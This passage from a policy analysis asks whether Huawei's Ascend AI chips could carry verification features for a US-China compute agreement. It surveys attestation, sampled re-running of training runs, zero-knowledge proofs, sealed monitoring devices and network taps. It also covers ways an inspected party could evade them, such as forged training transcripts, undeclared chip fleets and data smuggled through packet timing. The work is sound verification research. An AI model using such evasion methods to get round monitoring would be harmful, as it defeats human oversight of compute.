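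Customer attestation would be useful to a foreign government only if Huawei let the chips answer an outsider's challenges and let someone else witness the creation of the keys, and if the chips' owner agreed to the checks. Washington has some influence over owners, because it could refuse to license Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre unless the operator reported every accelerator on the site, including Huawei's. Huawei would then have to allow the reports or risk losing the customer. Beijing might tolerate that in Malaysia, but it would also see how easily American officials could use a feature built for customers, and it might tell Huawei to leave the feature out of the next chip.

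Foreign customers who rent Huawei's chips through the cloud could get attestation from chips inside China. On 30 November Huawei began selling overseas customers access to Ascend 950 clusters, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). TechNode does not say where the chips are. If some are in China, a foreign customer who asked for attestation would get signed statements from chips there, which no government has managed to obtain. However, the customer might not be free to share them. China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval, and Huawei could write a similar ban into its contracts.

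### What Huawei showed the British

Huawei has opened its products to a foreign government before. In 2010 it set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury because British officials were worried about the equipment it was selling to telecoms companies. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could read the source code. In 2013 a parliamentary committee complained that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then created an oversight board, chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

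The board's early reports were reassuring. From 2018, however, it gave only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. Its 2019 report described one product containing 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. British experts blamed the faults on bad engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei couldn't reliably build an identical program twice from the same source. An attestable Ascend could have the same problem. Its fingerprint would identify the firmware, but to know what the firmware did, an inspector would have to build it from the source code and get a matching fingerprint.

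In January 2020 British ministers decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and to cap its share of the rest at 35%. That May, the United States restricted Huawei's ability to have chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with Huawei's replacement parts. In July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

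Britain learned a lot about Huawei's engineering from the centre but couldn't get the company to improve it quickly. Huawei could fairly conclude that openness had not protected its market. The inspectors never reported finding a Chinese state backdoor, yet critics quoted their findings on poor code, and an American decision then brought about the ban. But Huawei sold equipment in Britain for ten years after the centre opened, and without the centre it might have lost that business sooner.

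A buyer of Ascend chips would face the supply problem from the start, because the chips' logic dies and memory come from several sources. An evaluation of one version might be of little use in assessing the next.

### Does American policy create any demand?

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (May 2025) gives buyers no reason to want an attestable Ascend, because it is based on how Huawei made the chips, which attestation would not change. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that it is connected to a breach of American export controls, and BIS presumes that Huawei made its Ascends without the American licences it needed.

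Under these rules, being aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, so BIS put every potential buyer on notice by publishing the guidance. Lichtenbaum (2025), a former Commerce Department official, writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS did the same in 2022 with a list of aircraft flown to Russia. He adds that BIS staff told industry groups that even supplying a part for an Ascend server, or updating software that supported the chip, could lead to penalties. He finds the legal basis for that unclear.

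Attestation could make things worse for a buyer in this position, because a chip that signs its own identity is good evidence that its owner has hardware Washington considers illegal. Anyone who was nervous about the guidance but bought Ascends anyway would probably prefer chips without attestation.

The guidance applies only to use without BIS's authorisation, though, so BIS could authorise foreign companies to use Ascends that carried agreed features and reported to an agreed inspectorate. Huawei would gain customers who are now afraid of American penalties, and Washington would not have to supply any memory or tools. Beijing would dislike the implication that Huawei needed American permission to sell a Chinese chip to Malaysia. The guidance also exempts anyone who obtains a chip purely for technical evaluation, including destructive testing, so American laboratories could already examine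 how well an Ascend protects its keys.

The American AI export programme mostly competes with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to sell complete packages abroad, from hardware and models to security. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the benefits, including faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A buyer who wants attestation can get it with Nvidia chips in one of these packages. This might push Huawei to offer it too, but only where it competes with Nvidia for the same customer.

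American rules are weakening that competition in several countries. Under the November rule, Nvidia needs a licence to sell its AI chips to non-American companies in Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries. A Thai company that can't get Nvidia chips may turn to Huawei, but it would have little leverage to demand extra features from its only remaining supplier. If the Chip Security Act then puts location checks on exported American chips, Huawei could advertise that its chips have none. Egypt's armed forces, for example, might well want a chip that reports only to them.

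### How much of China's computing could this reach?

The Egyptian order and a Malaysian purchase of 16,000 chips would together be about 1.2% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If exports grew to a tenth of this year's output, they would have the computing power of about 88,000 H100s, or roughly 3% of what China probably has now. The exported chips would also be in other countries, so Washington would learn nothing about data centres in China from their reports.

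Foreign demand could affect China's own data centres only through the chip's design. Huawei is unlikely to design a separate Ascend for 1% of its output, so it would probably put the circuit in every chip or in none. Chinese hospitals and banks that rent computing have the same reasons to want attestation as foreign ones, and they matter far more to Huawei. If enough of them asked for attestation, the circuit could spread through China without foreign pressure.

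Huawei could still disable the circuit in chips for the Chinese market. If it permanently broke a connection in the silicon, inspectors could not use the circuit in those chips. If it used a firmware setting instead, the circuit could be switched on in chips already installed under a later agreement. Inspectors would still have to test the circuit and decide whether to trust the keys, but the two governments might not have to wait for a new chip.

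## Can the features reveal little enough for Beijing to accept them?

A security circuit that Huawei built for hospitals and banks could also send reports to foreign inspectors, if Beijing allowed it. The inspectors would need to know whether China had followed an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Beijing would want the reports to reveal nothing else about its models, training data, customers, military sites or chip designs. It would also refuse any feature that let a rival switch the chips off. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools can make rules on AI credible without exposing state or company secrets.

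### What nuclear scientists did about secrets

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds a warhead, but a physicist could also learn a lot about the warhead's design from the full reading. American, Russian and IAEA scientists therefore developed information barriers. The detector sits in a shielded box with a simple computer, which compares the reading with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red lamp that shows the result.

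Both sides have to trust the box. The warhead's owner worries that it might store or transmit the reading, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to give a passing result. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Britain and Norway built an information barrier together, which shows that a country with nuclear weapons and one without can agree on the hardware. Chinese scientists know the field too, and in 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described a scheme for recognising real warheads while hiding their design from the inspector.

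No treaty has yet used an information barrier on warheads. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a simpler, related device that measured neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can check such a measurement against an objective standard, but that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. A green lamp that signals compliance would therefore work much better for a numerical limit on computation than for a rule that models must be safe.

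### Re-running samples of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the scheme that much later work builds on. During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the chip's firmware would copy those weights to the owner's storage and record their hash. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the matching transcripts.

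The inspectors would never read the transcripts. The developer would load them into a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides had checked and that had no outside connection. The cluster would confirm that the hashes matched and re-run parts of the training. It would report only whether the run had followed the rule, much as the shielded box lights a lamp. Beijing could also keep foreigners out of its data centres, because Shavit's proposal would let the owner send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

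Suppose China had agreed not to use more than 10^26 operations to train any model, and had the computing power of 2 million H100s. Shavit's formula counts only snapshots taken after a run has passed the limit, so this example concerns a run that reaches twice the limit. If the second half took 30 days, it would need at least 38,600 chips, or 1.9% of the total. If each chip recorded a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips would hold at least one by the end. A chip picked at random would expose the run with probability

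q = 0.0193 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0183

and n chips picked at random would expose it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

Inspecting 125 chips a month would give a 90% chance of catching the run, and inspecting 250 would give a 99% chance. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so two could check 125 a month. If the limit were 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to check about 1,250 chips a month for the same 90% chance. Either way, they would need a complete list of China's chips.

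The developer could still hand over a false transcript. Suppose the transcript divides the run into 1,000 segments and the trusted cluster re-runs 30 chosen at random. If 10% of the segments were false, the cluster would have a 96% chance of re-running at least one of them. But if the developer had joined the records of two different runs, only the segment with the join would be false, and the cluster would have a 3% chance of re-running it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends catching such a join with tests that need little compute and can be run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

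Re-running is also slow. Thirty segments of a 10^26-operation run total 3 × 10^24 operations, which would take 1,000 H100s about 87 days at 40% of peak speed. The trusted cluster would need several thousand chips, or inspectors would have to settle for shorter segments.

Nobody has yet shown that these tests would catch every false transcript a determined state could produce. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't know which weights the chips will record. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which laboratories now rely on heavily, because the model generates much of its own training data during training.

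The trusted cluster would also need a site and a supplier. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and run the chips, while the inspected country's guards control the surrounding room and check everything that leaves it. American inspectors would be very unlikely to choose Ascend chips. If the cluster were in China, Washington might therefore have to license the export of its own inspection equipment.

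### A root of trust under Chinese control

Shavit's snapshots are only as reliable as the firmware that records them. A Huawei circuit with Chinese keys would ease Beijing's fear of foreign access, but the Americans would need evidence that it worked as Huawei said.

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from Huawei's Zurich research centre. It changes the firmware of an Ascend 910A so that the chip can attest to its software and hide a customer's model and data from the host computer. The change slowed a Llama 3 model by 0.028% and needed no new hardware, so basic attestation might reach some existing Ascends sooner than the one to three years that new chips would take.

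However, the prototype protects customers from a cloud company. It assumes that the chip is trustworthy and accepts firmware signed by the manufacturer. It also doesn't address side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as a chip's power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between commercial attestation and the kind that could resist a state with physical access as substantial but narrowing. The security record of Western products is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's equivalent technologies.

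#### China's own trusted-computing standard

Beijing has dealt with foreign roots of trust before. An industry group led by American companies designed the Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that measures a computer's software as it starts and signs the result. Chinese officials did not want to depend on foreign security chips and encryption, so in 2007 the State Cryptography Administration published a specification for a Chinese equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which uses Chinese algorithms and became a national standard in 2013. Since 2019, China's cybersecurity rules for important networks have provided for similar checks, with the results sent to the operator's security centre.

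The two systems later became more compatible. The current version of the American-led design, an international standard since 2015, can use Chinese algorithms, and the Chinese company Nationz makes chips for it. An agreement on AI chips could likewise set a common format for signed statements and let each country use its own algorithms and keys. American inspectors could check Chinese signatures because the algorithms are public. But the Chinese standard was never meant to convince a foreign government, and a valid signature wouldn't prove that Huawei had built the circuit honestly.

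#### Inspecting the circuit and its firmware

Inspectors would have to look inside the chip to establish that. Huawei would disclose the design of the security circuit. The inspectors would then pick finished chips at random, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security circuit to save time, which would also keep the rest of the Ascend secret. But the inspectors would need to know that the rest of the chip couldn't bypass the circuit, so they would want to see more of it.

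Even full access might not settle the matter. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey from this year that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

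Firmware needs its own protection, because anyone who can sign an update can change what the chip reports. The two governments could require that both of them sign every update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could also stop working unless its owner regularly installed a signed update, for instance every three months. If Washington had to sign those updates, it could disable the chips by refusing. A safer design for Beijing would require both signatures to change the firmware but let the chip keep running its current version without new ones. Washington could then no longer stop the chip by refusing to sign, though it could still block a Chinese security patch.

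### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A developer could publish a model's hash and then prove that a particular answer came from that model, without revealing the weights. Inspectors could check the proof on their own computers, so they would not have to trust an Ascend chip or take one apart. In principle, this design suits Beijing better than any other.

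In practice the proofs take too much computation. Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic methods were too inefficient for the largest training runs, and recent progress has mostly been on inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation because it doesn't prove every step. The developer commits to the intermediate values, the inspector picks a path through the network, and the developer reveals the values along that path so that the inspector can check the arithmetic. This exposes a little of the model, which a zero-knowledge proof could hide with more computation. The method is designed to catch a developer who substitutes a different model, but catching one who forges the whole record is still an open problem.

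Inspectors could instead re-run a sample of the model's answers in the trusted cluster. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which gives a developer an excuse for mismatches and a way to hide messages. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a re-run can reproduce an answer bit for bit without special software, provided it uses the same hardware, software and model and processes the same number of requests together.

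For Chinese models that would often mean putting Ascends in the trusted cluster, and American inspectors might suspect that those chips contain a backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest also converting the code to run on chips that the inspectors trust, which would give at least an approximate match. Simulating an Ascend in software would avoid the problem, but one expert they interviewed estimated the computing overhead at around 10,000 times.

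### Sealed devices outside the chip

Separate devices could be ready much sooner than new circuits inside the chip. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy them in as little as several months of focused effort. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory and inspect them more thoroughly than they could inspect an Ascend.

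The most ambitious version is the flexible guarantee design, whose "guarantee processor" sits in a tamper-proof box with the accelerator and can read everything that enters or leaves it. The processors in different boxes combine their records into one signed statement about a training run. Beijing would worry about a device that could see every model and dataset. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* addresses this by making the whole design public, so Chinese engineers could check what the processor can send.

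If someone opened the box, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys. Nobody could trigger that circuit remotely, because it would have no link to the guarantee processor. The designers offer a version that destroys the accelerator, which Beijing would presumably decline. Beijing would also want processors that only verified compliance and could not block a computation.

An early version of the box might simply use the network card already in each server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. It would be easier to defeat, but Huawei could fit it to Ascend chips already in use.

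### Monitoring the links between servers

Inspectors could also monitor the cables. Baker and colleagues find that taps between individual accelerators would reveal the most, but engineers would have to alter some of the fastest and most secret parts of the system to install them. Taps between servers would be easier to install, but at 100 gigabytes a second, each would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample of the traffic. Nobody yet has a complete method for using such traffic to check whether a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

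Cankaya and colleagues move the tap to the links between the data centre and the outside world. Their device hashes the traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors can later pick some hashes and ask the operator to load the original data into a trusted facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, regardless of the amount of traffic.

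Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. An optical splitter gives the Chinese operator a copy of every signal that goes to the inspectors, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left. The device also changes the timing of data packets and rewrites their spare fields, since the operator might otherwise use either to smuggle information out. Both sides contribute to the random numbers used for these changes, so neither can predict them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

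The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out through the monitored cables, but it would not rule out that one had taken place. Inspectors would need cameras or guards to make sure nobody carried a drive out of the building or added another cable. The operator would also have to store all the traffic, including customers' requests, for as long as the inspectors might ask about it.

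| Design | What it reveals | To whom | What both sides must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese root of trust | Signed statements, the security circuit's design and the insides of sampled chips | Inspectors | That every chip matches the inspected design and nobody has copied its keys | Huawei prototype for customers; unproven against a state |
| Re-running samples | Hashes and a verdict | Inspectors; the full records go only into the trusted cluster | The cluster, and the tests for false transcripts | Parts work in research; false transcripts remain a problem |
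| Zero-knowledge proofs | The result and a proof | Inspectors, or anyone the developer allows | The mathematics, and that the developer has proved every relevant computation | Improving for inference; too costly for the largest training runs |
| Sealed device | Agreed statements, such as "under the limit" | Whoever the agreement names | The device's processor and enclosure | Designs on paper; some components exist |
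| Tap on outside links | Hashes of traffic and a verdict | Inspectors; challenged records go only into the trusted facility | The facility, the optical parts and the guards on the building | Detailed design; no demonstration yet |

### Does revealing less prove less?

The trusted cluster can examine complete records and still release very little. Yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 training runs come to 125 bytes, while the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used similar technology for confidential safety tests.

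The agreement would have to fix the inspectors' questions in advance, as well as limit the answers. If inspectors could ask whether a run was above or below any figure they chose, ten questions would narrow its size to about a thousandth of the possible range.

Some methods that reveal less also prove less. A power meter outside a server room reveals little about a model, but Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, and there is no simple way to infer it from power readings. If China had the computing power of 2 million H100s and the resulting estimate of its total computation were wrong by 5%, it could hide the work of 100,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% of peak speed. Chip designs involve a similar trade-off, since inspectors could suspect a bypass in any part of the Ascend that Huawei kept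 hidden.

A bare verdict also makes mistakes hard to clear up. If 1% of honest runs failed the test and China declared 1,000 runs a year, inspectors would have about ten false alarms to resolve each year, and Chinese developers might have to reveal more to clear themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that human auditors could receive a small, fixed amount of extra information, or that AI auditors could investigate inside the trusted cluster and then have their memory wiped. Current models could probably do much of the auditing, but both governments would have to trust the model they chose.

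The designers have two main replies to the charge that secrecy weakens verification. One is that the inspectors can keep secrets too. Shavit points out that a developer must commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests it will face, just as the IAEA does not disclose all its methods. Beijing might object that a secret test could be used to extract information, but it could limit that risk by controlling how much information leaves the cluster.

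They also respond by proposing to combine methods. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of evidence, including chips, external devices, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Harack and colleagues propose running two technical systems in parallel, one based on security features already in some AI chips and the other on network hardware. If each system caught a violation 70% of the time and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 91% of the time. But both systems send their evidence to the same neutral data centre, so a flaw there could defeat both, and the true figure would be lower.

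Military sites are harder to fit into these schemes. A zero-knowledge proof or a yes-or-no verdict can hide what a military computer is doing, but inspectors still have to confirm that the computer exists and that nobody has tampered with it. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centres built into shipping containers, which a military could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. Nobody has worked out how to do this, and Beijing would probably insist on an outright exemption for military sites.

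For commercial data centres, external devices and a trusted cluster could probably reveal little enough for Beijing to consider them, if the inspectors could not change the questions or stop the chips. Neither would require Huawei to show anyone the inside of an Ascend, and the devices would also cover chips already in use. Beijing would still want something in return for letting inspectors install the devices, but it might ask for less than it would for a redesigned chip. If the devices worked well enough, Washington would also have less reason to bargain for the redesign.

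## Would either side have reason to cheat?

Inspectors can use a sealed device or a trusted cluster to check only the chips connected to it, so China could answer every question about its declared data centres truthfully and still break the agreement elsewhere. The United States could cheat too, since it would control most of the rewards and receive the reports. The temptation to cheat would depend mostly on what the agreement restricted. China would gain little by hiding chips from a simple count, but a few thousand hidden chips could help it a lot under a limit on training runs, and the number it would need keeps falling as algorithms improve.

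### Four ways China could fall short

China could leave some chips off the list it gave to inspectors. Even if it meant to honour the rest of the deal, it would have a reason to hide smuggled chips, because an honest list would help American prosecutors find the smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting of smuggled chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, and the true total is probably higher.

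China could also put the features only on exported or civilian chips. That would be cheating only if the agreement covered the other chips too. An agreement that named only Huawei's Ascends, for example, would miss the accelerators that Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba design. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as these companies make more chips. Beijing could speed up that shift without breaking such an agreement.

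Huawei could also accept memory or tariff relief now and keep postponing the chip with the security circuit. New chips are often late for honest reasons, so American officials would find it hard to prove bad faith. But Huawei has just brought its next training chip forward by three quarters, so a long delay to the circuit alone would look suspicious.

Finally, China could keep to the agreement until its own factories could make what foreign suppliers had been providing, and then leave. If the agreement had an exit clause, China could do this without lying or breaking a rule.

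| Inducement | What it encourages most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Withdrawal, and chips without features that use Chinese memory | Imports free Chinese memory for other chips and lose value as CXMT grows |
| Chipmaking tools | Withdrawal | China keeps the machines |
| Tariff relief | Delay | The relief would start years before the new chips appeared |
| Matching limits on both countries | Undeclared chips | A limit makes computing outside it more valuable |
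| Export sales | Features on exported chips only | Foreign customers check only the chips they use |
| Lower shared risk | Undeclared chips, kept as insurance | Each government fears that the other is hiding some |

### When would cheating pay?

Suppose p is the chance that Washington notices cheating and responds, F is what China would then lose, and T is what China gains by cheating. China has no reason to cheat if pF is at least T. The memory quota discussed earlier gives a rough figure for F. With 4 million stacks of older memory, Huawei could make 400,000 extra Ascend 910Cs, which would sell for about $6 billion a year. The memory would cost about $1 billion, so the quota is worth at most $5 billion a year to China, before Huawei's other costs.

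T is harder to estimate. It is only the extra value of using chips in secret, for instance to train a military model that Washington didn't know about. If Huawei hid 15,000 chips, or 1% of this year's output, they might be worth $225 million, but that isn't part of T because Huawei could earn it by selling them openly. The table shows how high p would have to be to deter China for three invented values of T.

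| Value of cheating | Three years of memory still to come | Two years | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 7% | 10% | 20% |
| $4 billion | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| $8 billion | 53% | 80% | Losing the memory is not enough |

If Washington had a one-in-three chance of catching a $4 billion breach, the breach would not be worth the risk for China at the start but would be in the final year. These figures assume that the memory keeps its value. If Chinese factories had halved the value of a year's imports by the end, Washington would need a 40% chance of discovering even the $1 billion breach to deter it.

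### What inspectors can learn from a sample

The formula used earlier for exposing a forbidden training run also gives the chance of finding at least one chip without the features in a random sample of declared chips:

| Declared chips without the features | 50 inspected | 300 inspected | 3,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

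These odds are good enough to make large-scale cheating on declared chips foolish, and they take little effort to achieve. Three thousand chips are 0.2% of the Ascends that Huawei is making this year, and the odds hardly depend on how many chips China has in total.

Sampling can't detect chips at undeclared sites, because inspectors can draw only from the chips on the list. If China declared a million chips, all with working features, and kept 50,000 more elsewhere, inspectors could test the whole million and find nothing wrong, which might make them more confident than they should be.

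*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes undeclared chips at declared data centres from those at undeclared ones. At a declared site, inspectors can compare the building with its plans and search the areas that are supposed to contain no chips. For undeclared sites, Baker and colleagues suggest satellite and infrared images, visits to suspicious buildings and records from companies that supply data centre equipment. They expect a well-hidden site with strong security to be hard to detect with these methods.

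*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for data centres. This is difficult because SMIC also makes other advanced chips. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If inspectors couldn't account for 1% of them, the missing 7,200 wafers a year could contain the logic dies for about 108,000 Ascend 910Cs, assuming 30 good dies per wafer as before.

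Huawei couldn't finish most of those chips today, since they would need more than 860,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The memory shortage probably limits secret production better than inspectors could, and a generous memory quota would weaken that limit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes continuous monitoring of chip factories and unique chip identifiers. Inspectors could also use tamper-evident seals like those on nuclear material. These measures wouldn't account for chips made before the monitoring began.

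### What could a hidden fleet compute?

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 40% of that speed, it performs about 1.26 × 10^22 in a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s, so a hidden share of it could do the following:

| Hidden share | Equivalent in H100s | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^26 |
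|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,800 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 330 days |
| 5% | 44,000 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 66 days |
| 10% | 88,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 33 days |

These figures are probably too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that H100 equivalents measure only peak arithmetic and leave out memory and software, both weak points for Huawei. If the chips averaged 20% of their peak speed, the 1% fleet would need almost two years to reach 10^26.

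A fleet of that size might be hard to spot. If each H100's worth of computing drew 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 8,800 would draw about 18 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts each.

Outside estimates are also much too rough to reveal a gap of 8,800. The range in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is about 150 times as wide as the fleet. American intelligence agencies may know more, but they would need far more precise information to detect a gap that small.

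### How much is a small fleet worth as algorithms improve?

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the company's models have improved (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released this year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an inadequate guide to what a model can do. By the estimate above, 1% of Huawei's chip output could perform 10^26 operations in a year.

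backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply in the same thread pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may be among those that used more. It guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations. If the latest methods are three times as efficient, a similar model would still need 10^26 today.

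Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast such requirements fall. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Within families of models trained in the same way, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the training compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Better algorithms added another 0.297 units a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

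e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Estimates are highly uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50. The next table shows how many H100s would have to run for a year to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 times | 8,000 | 1,300 | 220 |
| 50 times | 8,000 | 160 | 3 |

At the central estimate, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years to block equally capable models. In the earlier example of random snapshots, inspectors had to check 125 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching a run over the limit. With the lower limit, they would have to check about 4,500 a month.

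The bottom right of that table is doubtful because Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many don't. In an invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A fleet of 220 chips would miss some of the gains that a large laboratory gets.

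A hidden project would also be slow to discover new methods, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With as many researchers as a leading laboratory but 1% of its research compute, a hidden project would progress about 13% as fast.

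But a hidden project could copy methods others had found. *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's proposal for delaying superintelligence until 2040, would make all AI research public, which would give a hidden project access to the algorithms. The project could also start from a published model instead of training one from nothing. Reinforcement learning, which follows initial training, can substantially raise a model's capability without changing its initial training results. Kaplan's data include three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical initial training results but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

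The value of a hidden fleet of chips also depends on what the other side is doing. If American companies are training freely on the equivalent of 14 million H100s, another 8,800 in China will not change the balance, and better algorithms help both sides. If both countries have stopped at an agreed limit, the same 8,800 could put China ahead. The payoff from cheating, T, is therefore small under an agreement that only counts and locates chips, and much larger under a ceiling or a pause. The weaker agreement would be easier to keep, but it would also restrain both countries less.

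### American temptations

#### Exempt military computing

If military data centres were exempt from matching features, Washington could move a forbidden project into one, and Beijing would have as much trouble detecting it as Washington would have finding hidden Ascends. Exempting the same percentage of each country's computing would favour the United States. On the round numbers used earlier, 1% of American computing equals 140,000 H100s, enough for about 18 runs of 10^26 operations a year, while 1% of China's equals 20,000, enough for two or three.

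#### New controls under another name

The United States could also keep its written promise but take back the benefit another way. It might license the agreed memory and then restrict the equipment Huawei needs to package it. Licence terms can also make a permission less valuable, as the H200 shows. Forkast reports that since January 2026 American officials have reviewed applications case by case under six conditions, including independent laboratory reviews and caps on shipments. It concludes that these conditions have made the Chinese market commercially untenable for Nvidia's most advanced hardware. That seems too strong, since Nvidia had $2.4 billion of sales there in one recent quarter and Beijing itself limits imports. Still, a Chinese negotiator would want a promise that the memory stacks will be delivered, because a licence alone doesn't guarantee delivery.

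Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Washington as choosing between transactional deals with China and strict enforcement of US controls, with a middle path more likely than either. That path could easily lead to this kind of breach, because one department could deliver the memory while another wrote the next restriction, without either thinking it was cheating.

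#### Intelligence from the features

American officials could use the chips' reports for purposes China had not agreed to. Location checks could expose smuggled chips, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses them as a tool for enforcing export controls. Workload reports might also show which Chinese companies were short of computing power. The agreement could forbid these uses, but Beijing couldn't tell whether a new sanction was based on a chip's report or an informant's tip.

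*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that AI makes the problem worse, because better analysis improves detection but also extracts more unrelated secrets from the same data. A report that seemed harmless when the two sides signed might reveal much more when analyzed with models from two years later. Beijing would then have a reason to limit its reports even if it was complying with everything else.

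### Remedies and where they fail

#### Phased benefits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes phasing in an agreement's terms, and a chip bargain could do the same with the monthly memory shipments described earlier. This would discourage Huawei from delaying, because it would get little until it delivered something. It would also limit what either side loses if the other cheats.

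Phasing the benefits works badly near the end, because China would have nothing more to lose after the last shipment and could foresee this from the start. Phasing also doesn't help reveal a hidden site.

#### Automatic suspension

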